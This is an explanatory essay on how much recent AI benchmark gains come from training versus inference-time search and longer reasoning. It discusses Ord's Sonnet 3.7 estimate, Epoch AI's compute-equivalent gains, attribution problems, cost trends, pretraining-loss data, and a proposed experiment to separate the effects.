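Standard reinforcement learning rewards each answer as if the model would be sampled only once. A different objective makes more sense if developers plan to sample many answers and choose among them. Ousherovitch and Tewari derive such an objective for each selection procedure by working out how much a small change in an answer's probability would change the final result.

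For sampling with a perfect verifier, this shifts training towards questions the model seldom solves. For best-of-N, the weight on an answer is N · P^(N−1), where P is the share of answers with a lower reward. With N = 16, an answer that beats 95% of the others gets a weight of 7.4, while one in the middle of the ranking gets 0.0005, because it would almost never be selected. For majority voting, the weight is greatest when the right answer is close to winning the vote, and small when it is already sure to win. The measured benefit for majority voting was small. With 64 votes, the best version solved 26.2% of MATH problems, compared with 23.9% after standard fine-tuning, and the standard error on each figure is about 2 points.

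*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) trains the selection as well. The model writes several independent attempts at a problem, then reads a set of them and writes a final answer. Only the final answer earns a reward. To credit each attempt, the program forms many overlapping sets and measures how often each set leads to a correct final answer. Suppose there are three attempts, A, B and C, and the model succeeds 80% of the time after reading A and B, 50% after A and C, and 20% after B and C. The average is 50%. The sets containing A do 15 points better than that, those containing B match it, and those containing C do 15 points worse. Training then makes attempts like A more likely, even if A's own answer was wrong, because something in A helped the model reach the right final answer.

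Hamid and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model with SPIRAL and with GRPO, using equal computation. They report that SPIRAL performed up to 15% better when the model both sampled and combined attempts. The attempts themselves also improved. On pass@k, which ignores the combining step, SPIRAL matched GRPO with up to 11 times fewer samples.

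## Measuring the shares of training and search

It is hard to say how much of a model's performance depends on training and how much on search, because training can store what a search finds, and a search draws its candidates from what the model has learned. Most published estimates instead compare training with inference compute, the computation a model uses to produce its answers. This includes every token the model generates, whether or not a score is used to decide what to do with it. One 10,000-token proof takes as many tokens as ten 1,000-token proofs from which a checker picks a valid one, but only the second case clearly involves a search.

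ARC Prize's two runs of o3 come closer to isolating the effect of search, because they differed in the number of attempts per puzzle but had the same average attempt length. The larger run used 170 times as many tokens and scored about 12 points higher. Most published comparisons change both the weights and the length of each attempt, which makes it much harder to divide the gain between training and search.

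### Reading the shares off a trend line

The best-known estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which users often call "3.6". He assumes that Anthropic used the older model as the base for training the newer one.

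Sonnet 3.7 can answer with different amounts of reasoning. Its scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. The older model scores slightly below that line. Ord attributes the vertical gap to reinforcement learning, because it is the difference between the two models' scores at the same output length. He attributes the rest of the improvement, up the line to Sonnet 3.7's best score, to inference.

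| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longer outputs used up to 30 times as many tokens, and whoever runs the model pays for those tokens on every question.

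Estimating the gap requires extending the line to an answer length at which nobody tested Sonnet 3.7, since even its shortest answers were about twice as long as the older model's. A straight line also fits poorly near 0% or 100%, where scores have to level off. This matters most for the 92% figure. When Ord used an S-shaped curve instead, training's share on that benchmark was larger, but still much smaller than inference's.

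The assumption about the base model has held up fairly well. In December 2026 Anthropic published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well they predict text before reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the release, the loss was nearly the same for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. This makes a large hidden improvement in pretraining unlikely, though it doesn't prove that 3.6 and 3.7 began from the same weights. Any such improvement would have inflated the gain at equal length, so reinforcement learning would have contributed even less than the table suggests.

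### An even split from similar data

Anson Ho and Arden Berg had reached a different answer from much the same data in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They expressed each gain as the extra pretraining that would have produced it. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for a family of models. They read off the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of the model without reasoning training.

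For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the "compute-equivalent gain" was between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Turning off extended thinking left about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Since the factors multiply, training and longer thinking would each contribute a factor of about 3.2 to a tenfold gain.

Ord objects that turning off extended thinking doesn't return a model to its old output length. By Epoch AI's count, Sonnet 3.7 with thinking off still wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older model. Ho and Berg's method attributes the whole gain of the non-thinking version to training, while the trend line attributes part of it to the longer answers. Ho and Berg had themselves noted the extra length as a source of uncertainty.

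Training's share of the gain also depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 80%, and longer traces then raise it to 95%. Training accounts for two thirds of the gain in percentage points, but only 47% in log-odds, the scale on which a logistic S-curve becomes a straight line. Both scales are valid, so a share is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

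### Why there is no single share

A larger problem would remain even with perfect data. Consider an invented model whose accuracy researchers have measured with and without training, and with and without search:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 20% | 50% |
| With training | 45% | 80% |

Search alone adds 30 points, training alone adds 25, and the two together add 60. The extra 5 points appear only when the model has both, so search's share of the gain depends on the order in which they are added. Search accounts for 30 points (50%) if it comes first and 35 points (58%) if it comes second. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the two orders and gives search 32.5 points, but nothing in the data requires splitting the extra 5 points equally.

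The order can matter far more than this. Reinforcement learning taught Sonnet 3.7 to use long traces well, and the older model might have gained little from writing longer ones. If it had gained nothing, adding length first would attribute 0% of the improvement on MATH to inference, while adding training first attributes 82%. The true figure when length is added first is probably above zero, since a model can also use extra tokens for repeated sampling and a vote. It can't be calculated from the published data, because nobody ran the older model at the longer lengths.

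The 82% is still a sensible estimate of how much of its improvement Sonnet 3.7 would lose if it had to keep its answers as short as the older model's, which is useful to someone paying for the tokens. It doesn't mean that 82% of the improvement would have happened without the training, though the phrase "mostly from inference-scaling" is easy to misread that way.

### Larger tasks need more tokens anyway

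Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). Models use more tokens partly because people give them bigger jobs. Paying a person for an eight-hour task costs eight times as much as for a one-hour task, so if a model's cost also rises eightfold, its cost relative to the person's stays the same. Greenblatt would therefore count a gain as inference scaling only when it comes from spending a larger fraction of what a person would cost.

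By that measure, a new model that handles longer tasks at the same fraction of human cost has improved in some other way. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The charts accompanying the argument use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but are not evidence of which kind of progress was more common. A reader proposed testing this by checking whether the cost of inference has been doubling faster than the length of the tasks models can complete.

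The objection is only a weak one against the Sonnet comparison, because both models answered the same questions. It is much stronger against extending that comparison to AI progress as a whole, since the mix of tasks has changed.

Falling prices give some evidence of improvement that doesn't depend on spending more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond or a mock AIME fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To estimate how much of this was due to technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left a decline of about a factor of 3 a year. The total cost of running these benchmarks still stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and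 wrote longer traces.

In November 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Higher spending on inference can't explain this result, but better training, a smaller model, shorter traces, cheaper hardware or a lower profit margin could. OpenAI might also have trained the cheaper model on answers that an expensive one found by searching.

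### How much inference replaces how much training

Researchers avoid some of these difficulties by measuring an exchange rate instead of dividing a gain into shares. The exchange rate is how much more inference compute a less trained model needs to reach the same score as a more trained one.

Jones (2021) measured the tradeoff between training and search in Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Using programs modelled on AlphaZero, Jones found that about 15 times as much tree search made up for a tenfold cut in training. Snell and colleagues (2024) studied the tradeoff in language models and found that, with extra inference compute, a small model could outperform one 14 times its size on mathematics problems that the small model sometimes solved unaided. On the hardest problems, more pretraining worked better.

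*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate based on the scores of many published models. Models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 111,300 for the models with more. The article gives the difference as 10^1.4, or about 25 times, but the two token counts differ by only about 14 times.

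Even a factor of 14 overstates the extra computation, because models with less training compute are usually smaller and so use less computation per token. By a common rule of thumb, the number of weights grows with the square root of training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would then have about 3.2 times fewer weights, and generating 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as much computation.

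These figures average the ten best models at each level of training compute, and those models also differ in age, data and post-training. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, since they were released on the same day and the larger one had nine times the training compute. The larger model scored higher at every token budget that Ruiloba Portilla examined. It also gained about five times as much from each additional token on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. But the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests tool use in customer conversations. Extra tokens therefore seem to be a poor substitute for training on some hard tasks. They also stop helping beyond a certain budget, so no single rate can apply across all tasks and budgets.

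The rate also depends on the kind of training. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score on AIME problems from roughly 20% to 80%, while multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, reinforcement learning compute was half as effective as inference compute. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning compute would therefore improve scores about as much as using three times as many tokens, and o1 did need about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same scores.

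A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning can look like a good use of compute early on and a very poor one later, because it adds much more to total training compute when reinforcement learning is already a large share. In Ord's illustration, an early increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining, or by 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

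One commenter replied that public comparisons can't support a general law, since the base model, the post-training and the test settings often all change between releases. That is a good reason to treat the factor of three as a rough description of a few OpenAI models. Developers can also train the next model on the best outputs of a run that used a lot of inference compute, so a gain that first came from inference may later come from training.

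### Pretraining speeds up in 2026

Ord expected inference to provide more of the later gains partly because pretraining growth had stalled and reinforcement learning was becoming too expensive to scale much further. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, however, called the stall a pause and attributed it to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models.

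OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability a model assigns to each token, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, which means it assigned the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 40%. A 2026 model that began producing major results in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47%.

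In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The data support the premise about pretraining for the period it described. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scored only slightly better on this measure than GPT-4, which is nearly three years older, so OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Four of the models show how much capability could rise while loss barely changed. The last column gives Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as reported by IT之家.

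| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four but scored below both reasoning models. The table can't show how much of the 22-point rise came from reinforcement learning and how much came from longer traces. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, and OpenAI adds that chain of thought doesn't lower it either.

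The premise no longer holds for 2026. The 82% and the other shares for Sonnet 3.7 are unaffected, because they describe two models from the earlier period with nearly equal loss. But the prediction that inference would have to provide most of the further gains has much less support if pretraining is improving quickly again. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, but does not say how much each contributed.

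Mowshowitz reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the newer tokens contain more text on average, each one is harder to predict, so the figures would understate progress around that time and could make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. But a change in 2024 is unlikely to explain a drop that began two years later.

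### An experiment that would separate them

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that larger inference budgets, heavier reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months, so their effects are mixed together in the historical record. More data on released models won't separate these effects by itself. Researchers would have to vary the weights, the number of tokens and the selection rule independently, and test every combination on the same questions.

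| What to vary | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Weights | The base model, the same model after imitating examples, and the same model after reinforcement learning |
| Tokens per question | 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000, as one long trace or as many short attempts |
| Selection rule | An answer picked at random, a majority vote, the model's own grading, or an outside checker |

Researchers outside the large companies could do this with an open model family such as Olmo 3, which has published weights from every stage of training. Varying the selection rule would take the least compute, because researchers could store each set of answers once and apply every rule to it. If a checker's choices were right more often than random picks from the same answers, the difference could only come from selection.

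This design would also show why a gain in accuracy can't always be divided between tokens and selection. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. An answer picked at random from sixteen independent attempts is still right 20% of the time. A perfect checker doesn't improve on 20% with a single attempt either, because there is only one answer to pick. With sixteen attempts and the checker, the chosen answer is right 97% of the time. The extra tokens and the checker together add 77 percentage points, though neither adds anything alone.

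A long trace is harder to analyze because no outside rule picks among its attempts. If accuracy rose with length, the model might be searching or doing a calculation that takes many steps, so researchers would also need to edit the traces, for example by reversing the verdict on a failed attempt. Making a base model write long traces is also difficult. Zhang and colleagues' base model did much worse when they forced it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, so a poor result might reflect the forcing rather than the weights.

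Models should be compared at the same budgets. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) criticises the first comparison of o1 and o3 on ARC Prize's puzzles because the two models never ran at the same cost. The cheaper o3 setting used more than ten times as much inference compute as o1's low setting, and the expensive one more than a thousand times as much. Forethought also recommends adding a curve for people and one for plain repeated sampling, to show whether a new method does better than brute force. METR (2026) also favours full curves of performance against spending, and prefers continuous scores, which reveal differences between models with fewer tests than pass-or-fail scores.

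Patel and Han (2026) crossed factors in this way in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, training small models on combinations of model recipes and data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At their largest compute budget, the newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. They could compare every recipe on every data set, which can't be done with released models alone.

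Ord says that people inside the leading companies could easily do the basic analysis, because they have both the base models and the reasoning models. Even the full experiment would measure only what training and search contribute when a model answers a question, so the benefit of any search done during training would count towards training.
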